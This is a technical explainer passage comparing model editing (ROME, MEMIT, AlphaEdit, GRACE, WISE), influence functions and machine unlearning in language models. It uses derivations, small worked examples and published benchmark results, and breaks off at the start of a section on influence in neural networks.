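# Model editing, influence functions and unlearning in language models: where they overlap and where they diverge

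## What does each of the three fields try to do?

Model editing, influence functions and unlearning all deal with what a language model has learned from its training data. Model editing changes a trained model so that it gives a specified new answer on a particular subject and otherwise behaves as before. An influence function is a formula that estimates, without retraining, how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove the effect of chosen training data, though many papers also use the word for suppressing chosen knowledge, regardless of where the model learned it. The practical reason for all three is that training a large model from scratch is too expensive to repeat every time a fact changes or someone withdraws a document.

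### How a language model comes to state a fact

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which papers write together as $\theta$. It takes in text, cut into short units called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT models reliably complete with "Seattle". Seen from outside, the model's "knowledge" of this fact is just the high probability of that continuation, as the model contains no table of facts. Papers in this area usually write such a fact as a triple: a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is located in) and an object (Seattle).

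Training makes the probability high. The training loss $L(z,\theta)$ on a piece of training text $z$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.001, the loss on that token is about 6.9; at a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$, lists the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter grew slightly, with one number per parameter. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of text, many thousands of times.

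As a result, each document changes many parameters, each of which is also changed by many other documents. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with an ordinary database, where a record is easy to change because it is stored in a known place.

### One author, three requests

Suppose a developer trains a model on a million documents, twelve of which give the birthplace of Petra Vanholt, an invented novelist, as Trieste. When a user asks where she was born, the model answers "Trieste". The developer receives three requests. Vanholt's publisher says she was born in Graz and wants the answer corrected. A researcher wants to know which documents led to that answer. The owner of the twelve documents, who never agreed to their use, wants the model to be as it would have been without them in the training data.

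The publisher is asking for model editing. The researcher is asking for training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. Influence functions are one way to do this. The third letter is a request for unlearning.

### Editing: a new answer inside a scope

*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) defines model editing as a search for new parameters. Given an input, the model's current answer and the desired answer, the editor must find parameters that produce the desired answer and leave all other predictions unchanged. Nobody can check every other prediction, so De Cao and colleagues checked a sample.

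Later papers mostly use a version with an explicit boundary. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, ask two things of the edited model. In simplified notation, with $f_{\text{old}}$ for the model before the edit and $f_{\text{new}}$ for the model after it, they are

$$
f_{\text{new}}(q)=a \ \text{ for every } q\in I, \qquad f_{\text{new}}(q)=f_{\text{old}}(q) \ \text{ for every } q\in O.
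$$

Here $a$ is the new answer ("Graz"). The set $I$ holds the inputs that the edit should affect, beginning with the question to edit ("Where was Petra Vanholt born?"), and $O$ holds the unrelated ones. Three measures follow from the formula. Reliability is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the original question. Generalisation is the same share for rephrasings, such as "What is Vanholt's native city?" Locality is the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model still agrees with the old one. (The vocabulary is not uniform: in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), "locality" means confining the edit to few parameters, and "specificity" covers the protection of other facts.)

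The scope of an edit is harder to define than the formula suggests. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, define it as every input whose true answer the edit affects, including logical consequences. If an edit changes Vanholt's birthplace from Trieste to Graz, her country of birth changes from Italy to Austria, and "True or false: Vanholt was born in Trieste" becomes false. Taken literally, the formula above fits only rephrasings, since it returns "Graz" for everything in scope and Graz is not a country. To cover these other cases, Yao and colleagues separately measure whether an edit carries over to related content, which they call portability. Some inputs outside the scope are also hard to classify. "Where was Vanholt's sister born?" looks very much like the edited question, but its answer should stay the same.

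Outside the edit's scope, the edited model should match the old one, even where the old one was wrong. If the model gave the wrong location for the Space Needle before an unrelated edit, a perfectly local edit keeps that mistake. De Cao and colleagues defend this standard because an operator may already have tested and analysed the old predictions at length, and unnoticed changes to them would undo that work.

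### Influence: the change in loss when one example goes

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from a counterfactual question: how would the model's predictions change without a particular training point? Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters trained on everything, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ the parameters trained on everything except example $z$. For a test case $z_{\text{test}}$, the quantity of interest is

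$$
L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta).
$$

For Vanholt, the test case is the question about her birthplace paired with the answer "Trieste", and $z$ is each of the million documents in turn. A positive value means that the loss rises when the document is removed, so the document supported the answer. A negative value means that the document worked against the answer, as an article about someone else named Vanholt who came from Ghent might. The signs are often confused because Koh and Liang's basic score measures the effect of giving an example more weight, which reverses the sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to language tasks, reverses it again, so a positive score marks an example whose removal should lower the model's confidence.

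Measuring these differences directly would take one retraining per document, a million in all. An influence function instead estimates each difference from the gradients and curvature of the loss at the model's existing parameters. This produces a list of scores and does not change the model.

The definition concerns the removal of a single example, which matters for Vanholt. If twelve documents all give Trieste, removing any one of them leaves eleven, and the answer may hardly change. Each document can then have a small influence even though the twelve together account for the whole answer.

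### Unlearning: closeness to a retrained model

Unlearning in the strict sense starts by dividing the training data $D$ into two sets. The forget set $F$ contains the data whose effect should be removed, here the twelve documents. The retain set $R$ contains the other 999,988 documents. The reference for success is the retrained model, which is the model that the same training procedure would produce from the retain set alone.

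Training involves chance, in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data give two different models. The exact definition therefore compares distributions. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it as follows: a procedure achieves exact unlearning if the models it can produce, with their probabilities, have the same distribution as the models that training on $R$ can produce. They add that large models can rarely meet this condition. The approximate version requires only that some chosen distance between the two distributions stay below a tolerance $\tau$. One popular choice borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what an output can reveal about any one record. Write $\Theta'$ for the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ for the retrained one. Then, for every set $S$ of possible models,

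$$
\Pr[\Theta'\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R\in S]+\delta,
$$

and the same must hold with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ exchanged. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both zero, this is exact unlearning. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, no outcome may be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. The distance can also apply to outputs instead of parameters, and Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, take that route: they look for the output distribution closest to that of the ideal retrained model.

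None of these definitions specifies in advance what the model should answer. A model that never saw the twelve documents might guess Vienna. It might also guess Trieste if other documents mention that Vanholt went to school there, and in that case a faithfully unlearned model should guess Trieste too. Yoon and colleagues also point out that a model that refuses every question about the forgotten material can differ clearly from the retrained one.

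*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning in the looser sense: the model must give any answer other than the original one on the forget set and the old model's answers elsewhere. The paper then names retraining as the ideal to approximate. "Paris" satisfies the definition for Vanholt, but a retrained model might give a different answer. Yoon and colleagues argue that "unlearning" should refer only to the retraining standard.

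The benchmark *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) closely resembles the Vanholt case. Maini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors from preset attributes, such as birthplace, with 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned models on the profiles, which means giving already trained models a short further round of training. The task is to make these models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the models could have learned about them only from the profiles. The reference model also takes little compute to make, since it only requires fine-tuning on the remaining authors. None of the four baseline methods they tried unlearned effectively by this test. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models. However, exposure in TOFU is far more concentrated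 than in the Vanholt case. Even the smallest forget set is 40 of 4,000 question-answer pairs, all from a brief final stage of training, whereas Vanholt's is twelve documents in a million.

### The three tasks side by side

| | Model editing | Influence functions | Unlearning (strict sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes in | A trained model, a question and a new answer | A trained model, its training data and a behaviour to explain | A trained model and a forget set, often with some of the retain set |
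| What it returns | A changed model | A score for each training example | A changed model |
| Does it alter the model? | Yes, usually through the parameters | No | Yes |
| What it is compared with | The requested answer inside the scope, the old model outside it | The model retrained without the example | The model retrained on the retain set alone |
| Result for Vanholt | "Graz" | A ranking of the million documents | Whatever a model trained on the other 999,988 documents would answer |

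The third row includes "usually" because some editors, such as SERAC, never change the original model's parameters. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, by Mitchell and colleagues, describes SERAC, which stores edits in a separate memory. A small classifier estimates whether a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a second model answers using that edit; otherwise, the original model answers.

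In the fourth row, editing differs from the other two fields because its definition involves no training data. One could instead define the ideal edit as the result of correcting the twelve documents to read "Graz" and retraining. Zhu and colleagues considered this approach natural and reliable, but impractical for a small change, since someone would have to find and rewrite every relevant passage and then pay for the training. They also noted that a retrained model would get corrected facts right only about as often as it gets other facts right, which is not very often for a model of middling accuracy. A publisher who wants "Graz" wants it every time, so the requested answer is a more useful standard for an editor, even where retraining would not meet it.

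### Separate origins

The three fields have different origins. Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how much a few data points can change an estimate. Koh and Liang brought the technique to modern machine learning in 2017 with experiments on image classifiers. They credit earlier work by Cook and Weisberg from 1980 and 1982.

Unlearning started in computer security. Cao and Yang (2015) introduced the term in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, with systems such as spam filters and malware detectors in mind. Their method stored a small number of sums over the training data, so that forgetting an example meant subtracting its share and recomputing the model. For one malware detector this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. They already used retraining as the standard, measuring "completeness" as the share of test inputs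 on which the unlearned and retrained systems gave the same prediction, even if that prediction was wrong. When training was random, the unlearned system only had to agree with one of the possible retrained systems, which is more lenient than the later exact definition.

Editing is the youngest of the three fields and developed around language models. Zhu and colleagues posed the task for these models in December 2020, and in 2021 De Cao and colleagues trained a second neural network to predict the parameter changes for a given edit. Later that year, *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues) extended the approach to models with more than ten billion parameters. In 2022 Meng and colleagues calculated an edit directly for a single layer, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) then made thousands of edits at once. The definition of the task has stayed the same since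 then, and *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) still requires an edit to change answers within a given scope and leave all others unchanged.

The fields' motives have always overlapped more than their methods. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues listed privacy among their reasons for editing, alongside stale facts and bias, because an operator might want to overwrite sensitive information that a model had memorised by accident. Maini and colleagues later distinguished editing from unlearning by arguing that editing aims to understand and manipulate models, not to protect privacy. Cao and Yang wanted unlearning partly so that users could remove wrong entries from a recommendation system, an aim similar to the publisher's wish to correct Vanholt's birthplace.

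## How does an edit change a single fact?

The best-known editors for language models calculate a change to one or a few matrices and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They rely on a hypothesis about where a transformer, the type of network behind GPT and most other language models, stores facts. A transformer represents each token as a vector, called the hidden state, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's hidden state, and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) adds something it computes from that token's vector alone.

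### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described them as a kind of memory. Leaving out constant terms, such a layer computes

$$
\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i .
$$

Here $x$ is the input vector, the keys $k_i$ are the rows of the layer's first matrix, the values $v_i$ are the rows of its second matrix, and $f$ is a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The more closely the input matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to its output.

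To test this, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the passages often shared only their last word, while in the upper layers they shared a topic, such as television shows. The evidence about values was weaker. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the next token of its key's top passage only about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical input also activates hundreds of these memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token differed from that of every memory in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the key-value memory description as one interpretation of what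 these layers do.

Meng and colleagues built their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on a related idea but use "key" and "value" for larger objects. Their key $k$ is the whole list of activations $f(x\cdot k_i)$, their value $v$ is the layer's whole output, and the second matrix $W$ maps the key to the value, so $v=Wk$. On this view, a fact is a pair of vectors linked by $W$, and no single row of $W$ has to contain it.

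### Causal tracing

To find out which layers matter for a fact, Meng and colleagues used a procedure called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls, because the model has lost information about the subject.
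3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but set one hidden state, at one token and one layer, back to its clean value. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which hidden states raise that probability when restored.

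Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers. Restoring their output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. A second group of important states appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

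From this, Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers supply a subject's properties when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later carries those properties to the end of the prompt. The layer where such a map peaks may not be the best layer to edit. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) found in *Behemoth* that this type of test had only limited use for choosing layers in small models trained on synthetic facts.

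### The ROME update

Suppose the edit is "Petra Vanholt was born in Graz". ROME needs a key that represents Vanholt and a value that leads the model to output "Graz".

For the key, written $k_*$, it runs the model on her name after 50 short random beginnings and averages the activations at the name's last token. For the value, $v_*$, it leaves the parameters fixed and uses gradient descent to find an output vector for the layer that makes "Graz" likely after "Petra Vanholt was born in". A second term in this search keeps the predictions after "Petra Vanholt is a" close to the old ones, so that she remains a novelist. (The target need not be a fact: Li and colleagues use a refusal as the target when they apply editors to unlearning.)

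The remaining step is to change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise behaves as much as possible as before. Call the change $\Delta$. The edit requires $(W+\Delta)k_*=v_*$, or equivalently $\Delta k_*=r$, where $r=v_*-Wk_*$ is the gap between the desired output and the present one. Many matrices satisfy this, so ROME picks the one that disturbs the outputs for other keys least. For an ordinary key $k$ the disturbance is $\Delta k$, and its average squared length over ordinary text is

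$$
\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta k\|^2=\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^\top),\qquad C=\mathbb{E}[kk^\top].
$$

The matrix $C$ records how strongly ordinary keys point in each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Minimising the disturbance under the condition $\Delta k_*=r$ is a standard problem with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector $\Lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta C=\Lambda k_*^\top$, so $\Delta=\Lambda k_*^\top C^{-1}$. Putting this back into the condition gives $\Lambda=r/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$, and therefore

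$$
\Delta=\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.
$$

Meng and colleagues reach the same formula by assuming that training made $W$ the best least-squares fit to its stored pairs, then solving for the best fit that also includes the new pair. The scale of $C$ cancels, so $C$ can be either an average or a sum. Every row of $\Delta$ is a multiple of the same row vector, which is why the method's name includes "rank-one".

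A small example shows what $C$ does. Let

$$
W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The layer currently returns $(1,1)$ for this key, so the gap is $r=(0,1)$. Next, $C^{-1}k_*=(0.25,1)$ and $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*=1.25$. The change is then

$$
\Delta=\frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}.
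$$

The edited matrix returns $(1,2)$ for $k_*$, as required. ROME puts most of the change in the second direction because it is rarer in ordinary text than the first. The output for a key of $(1,0)$ is now off by 0.2, and the output for $(0,1)$ is off by 0.8. Splitting the change evenly, so that its second row is $(0.5,0.5)$, would also produce $(1,2)$, but the average disturbance would be 1.25 instead of 0.8.

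### Scoring an edit

The three usual scores are reliability, generalisation and locality, though many papers call them efficacy, paraphrase score and specificity. Some benchmarks test them more strictly than others. The popular zsRE benchmark contains ordinary questions with rephrasings, and takes its locality questions from unrelated facts. Meng and colleagues found its locality score nearly useless for detecting damage, because damage is most likely to appear in facts about similar subjects.

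The CounterFact dataset contains 21,919 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". It uses false statements because the model initially gives them a low probability, which makes the edit harder. To measure locality, it includes prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true, such as other physicists. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. This test is lenient because a third answer may be more probable than both.

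On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on 100% of the edited statements and 96.4% of the rephrasings. The edited model preferred the correct answer for 75.4% of the neighbours, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the edited statements, but only 40.4% on the neighbours, because it tended to give the new answer for other subjects too.

### Many edits at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

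ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts a large batch. Put the new keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_1$, and the gaps between desired and present outputs as the columns of $R$. The change to one layer is then

$$
\Delta=RK_1^\top\,(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},
$$

where $C_0$ is $\lambda C$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of old associations against new ones. MEMIT treats the new facts as goals to approach, whereas ROME treats its one fact as a condition to meet exactly. In the example above, with $\lambda=1$, MEMIT's formula gives a second row of about $(0.11,0.44)$. The output moves from $(1,1)$ to about $(1,1.56)$ and stops short of $(1,2)$.

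MEMIT makes up for this partly by spreading each update over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J). It edits the lowest layer first, recomputes the activations, and gives each following layer a share of the remaining gap. After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the rephrasings. When ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row instead, the figures were 21.0% and 19.6%. MEMIT remains a common reference method, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent editors of this type.

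MEMIT still has to balance preserving old facts against storing new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove this trade-off by allowing changes only in directions where ordinary keys have almost no component. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and find the directions in which $K_0K_0^\top$ is close to zero. A projection matrix $P$ restricts the change $\Delta$ to these directions, so that $\Delta PK_0\approx 0$ and the layer's outputs for all the sampled keys stay almost the same. A further term limits changes to the outputs for the keys of earlier edits.

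In the two-by-two example, AlphaEdit could not change anything, because ordinary keys use both directions. If $C$ were $\mathrm{diag}(4,0)$, the method could put the whole change in the second direction, and a key of $(1,0)$ would return exactly what it did before. Real layers have thousands of directions, and few are completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free when its eigenvalue, which measures how much the sampled keys use it, is below 0.01. The resulting protection is approximate and covers only the kinds of keys the sample represents.

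Fang and colleagues compared the methods after making 2,000 CounterFact edits to the eight-billion-parameter model LLaMA3, in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edited statements, against 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. On neighbouring facts, AlphaEdit scored 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model, so the projection reduced the damage to these facts but did not prevent it.

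### Edits kept outside the original weights

Some editors leave the original parameters unchanged. SERAC, for example, stores edits in a separate memory. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2022) introduced GRACE, which attaches a lookup table to one layer. Each entry contains a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that the edited question produced just before that layer, and the value is a replacement output fitted to the desired answer by gradient descent. If a new question's hidden state lies within the radius of the nearest key, the stored value replaces the layer's output; otherwise, the layer works as usual. When a new edit falls near an old one with the same answer, GRACE enlarges the old entry's radius. If the answers differ, it sets both entries' radii to half the distance between their keys.

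GRACE's radius protects everything far from an edit, but rephrasings can easily fall outside it. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B with several methods. GRACE scored 0.93 for reliability and 1.00 for locality, but only 0.08 for generalisation.

The paper's own method, WISE, copies the second matrix of one feed-forward layer and trains only the copy, $W'$, on the edits. For each input, it measures how much the two matrices' outputs differ, $\|a(W'-W)\|$, where $a$ is the layer's list of activations. Training makes this number large for edited questions and small for unrelated ones. The model uses the copy if the number exceeds a threshold and the original otherwise. WISE also trains different groups of edits in different random subsets of the copy's parameters, then merges the results, to reduce interference between the groups. In the same test,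 it scored 0.77 for reliability, 0.72 for generalisation and 1.00 for locality.

IKE, a method from 2023, places the new knowledge in the prompt, as Fang and colleagues describe it, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A developer would put "Petra Vanholt was born in Graz" before each relevant question, and the model would answer from that text. The edit lasts only while the sentence is in the prompt. Without it, the model is still more likely to answer "Trieste".

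### Lower scores under realistic conditions

Most published results put reliability close to 100%, but much of this comes from how researchers run the test. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used editors to correct the ones a model had got wrong. They scored each edit the conventional way, then as they would score any question-answering system. The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama-2-7b-chat. The editors include FT-M, a fine-tuning method, and MEND, the trained editor from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. The last column comes from a subset of 1,000 questions.

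| Method | One edit, conventional scoring | One edit, realistic scoring | After 1,000 edits in a row, realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |

The average for single edits under realistic scoring is 38.5%. Yang and colleagues traced the gap mainly to two testing practices. One is teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer while the model predicts the next one. When the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model is given "Wilhelm Conrad" before it has to produce "Röntgen", even if it would have started with another name. The other is cutting off the model's output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any later text, and that text was often repetitive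 or contradictory. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", and the cut left only the correct "April 1st".

Cutting off the model's output affected ROME's score more than teacher forcing did. In a controlled test on Llama-3-8b with bare questions, the score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model could continue to its natural stopping point. With task instructions in the prompt, which help a model to stop, the same change lowered the score from 78.3% to 55.6%. Removing teacher forcing, also with instructions, lowered it from 93.0% to 85.1%.

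The edits appear to have had some effect, since the edited models often began with the right answer, but users read the whole reply. Yang and colleagues did not test methods such as IKE, and acknowledged that these might do better on question answering.

### Consequences that an edit misses

The edit to Vanholt's birthplace should carry over to related answers, such as her country of birth or a list of novelists from Graz. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. ROME's formula shows why they do not follow automatically. For any other key $k$, the output of the edited layer changes by

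$$
\Delta k=r\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.
$$

The change is large only for keys that resemble Vanholt's. A question that begins with Graz produces a key for Graz, so the edit may barely affect it. A question about Vanholt's country of birth produces her key and retrieves the new value, but ROME calculates that value to make "Graz" likely after one particular sentence, so it may not make "Austria" likely as well.

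Meng and colleagues confirmed that ROME's edits work in one direction only. GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. When an edit does spread, the model's text can include invented details. After the edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine, neither of which was in the edit. Benchmarks such as MQuAKE, which Fang and colleagues included in their additional tests, now check how edits spread by using questions whose answers depend on a chain of facts.

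### Damage after many edits

Each edit disturbs other keys a little, and the disturbances add up. ROME also estimates $C$ once, from ordinary text, so it doesn't specifically protect the keys of earlier edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested the cumulative effect by editing GPT-J one fact at a time. Scores on neighbouring facts fell steadily under both ROME and MEMIT, although MEMIT forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

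The last column of the table shows the results under realistic scoring. After 1,000 single edits in a row, ROME answered one question in a thousand correctly on each of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested. The average over all methods and models was about 9%, most of it due to FT-M. The edits also damaged unrelated answers, with locality averaging 21.3%. GRACE kept its perfect locality but almost never gave a correct new answer. WISE's reliability on LLaMA-2 was 80.2% under conventional scoring, close to what Wang and colleagues had reported for zsRE, but 19.5% under realistic scoring. MEMIT did better with larger batches, and best with all 1,000 edits at once, but no tested combination of method and batch size reached 30%.

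AlphaEdit was designed for long sequences of edits, and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) tests how long its protection lasts. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the original scores at 2,000 edits, including 99.3% on edited statements for Llama3-8B. At 5,000 edits, the score was between 48% and 50% on all four models they tested. Guessing would score about the same, because CounterFact only measures which of two answers is more probable. At 10,000 edits, the score had risen to 97.8% for GPT-J and 69.4% for Llama3-8B, but the other two models had not recovered. They could not tell whether GPT-J's recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation.

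General abilities declined more gradually. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. The model's ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

AlphaEdit does not transfer to every model. After 2,000 edits, it scored 99.8% on edited statements with Qwen2.5-3B, but only 48.9% with Phi-3 and 45.3% with Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that differences in model design are the cause. Gemma-2, for example, rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the hidden state, so a change to the matrix no longer has the effect that the formula assumes. Even where the scores matched those in the original paper, the edited models often produced incoherent text. A fault in the published code may be partly responsible, but the problem remained after Suresh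 and Hariharan replaced the suspect function, and they could not determine how much of it came from the editing itself.

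## How do influence functions estimate what a training example did?

Removing a training example entirely is hard to analyse, so the derivation of an influence function starts with a very small change in how much the example counts in training. The next step is to calculate how that change affects the loss on a test case, or query, such as the question about Petra Vanholt's birthplace paired with the answer "Trieste".

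### From a small change in weight to a score

Training on $n$ examples finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss. Now give one example $z$ an extra weight $\varepsilon$ and find the new minimum:

$$
\hat\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta).
$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ nothing changes, and at $\varepsilon=-1/n$ the example drops out. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every $\varepsilon$

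$$
\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon))=0 .
$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$ shows how fast the minimum moves:

$$
H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).
$$

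Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters move in each direction. Removal means following this rate for a distance of $-1/n$, which shifts the parameters by about $\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the query's loss gives the final estimate:

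$$
L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).
$$

As in the earlier definition, a positive score means the example supported the answer. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign convention but drops the factor $1/n$, which does not affect the ranking.

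The score is large when the two gradients point in similar directions, because a step that lowers the loss on the training example then also lowers it on the query. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is flat, since the parameters can move further in those directions before the loss on the other examples rises much. Scoring a whole dataset requires calculating the product of $H^{-1}$ and the query's gradient only once, then taking its dot product with each training example's gradient.

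### A model with one parameter

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each number $z$ is $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\hat\theta=4$. The gradient for the example 10 is $4-10=-6$, and the Hessian is 1. The estimated shift from removing 10 is therefore $\frac14\cdot1\cdot(-6)=-1.5$, which would move the parameter to 2.5, while retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

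The difference comes from treating a curve as a straight line. The exact minimum for any weight is

$$
\hat\theta(\varepsilon)=\frac{4+10\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.
$$

The curve's slope at $\varepsilon=0$ is 6, and a straight line with that slope reaches 2.5 at $\varepsilon=-\frac14$, where the curve reaches 2. The estimate is off because the Hessian still includes the removed example. The other three examples supply only three quarters of the curvature, and dividing $-1.5$ by $\frac34$ gives the correct shift of $-2$. This correction is called a Newton step. With a million numbers instead of four, it would change the shift by only about one part in a million. In larger models, though, an unusual example can supply much of the curvature in some direction even when the dataset is large.

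Estimating the change in a query's loss, rather than in the parameter, adds a second linear approximation. For a query of 5, the gradient of the loss at $\theta=4$ is $-1$, so the formula predicts that removing the example 10 raises the loss by $\frac14\cdot(-1)\cdot(-6)=1.5$. Retraining raises it by 4, from 0.5 to 4.5, so the formula gets the sign right but predicts less than half the true increase.

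Researchers usually estimate the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the individual estimates. For removing both 3 and 10, the predicted shift is $0.25-1.5=-1.25$, which gives a parameter of 2.75, whereas retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The error is larger than for removing 10 alone because removing both examples removes half of the curvature.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

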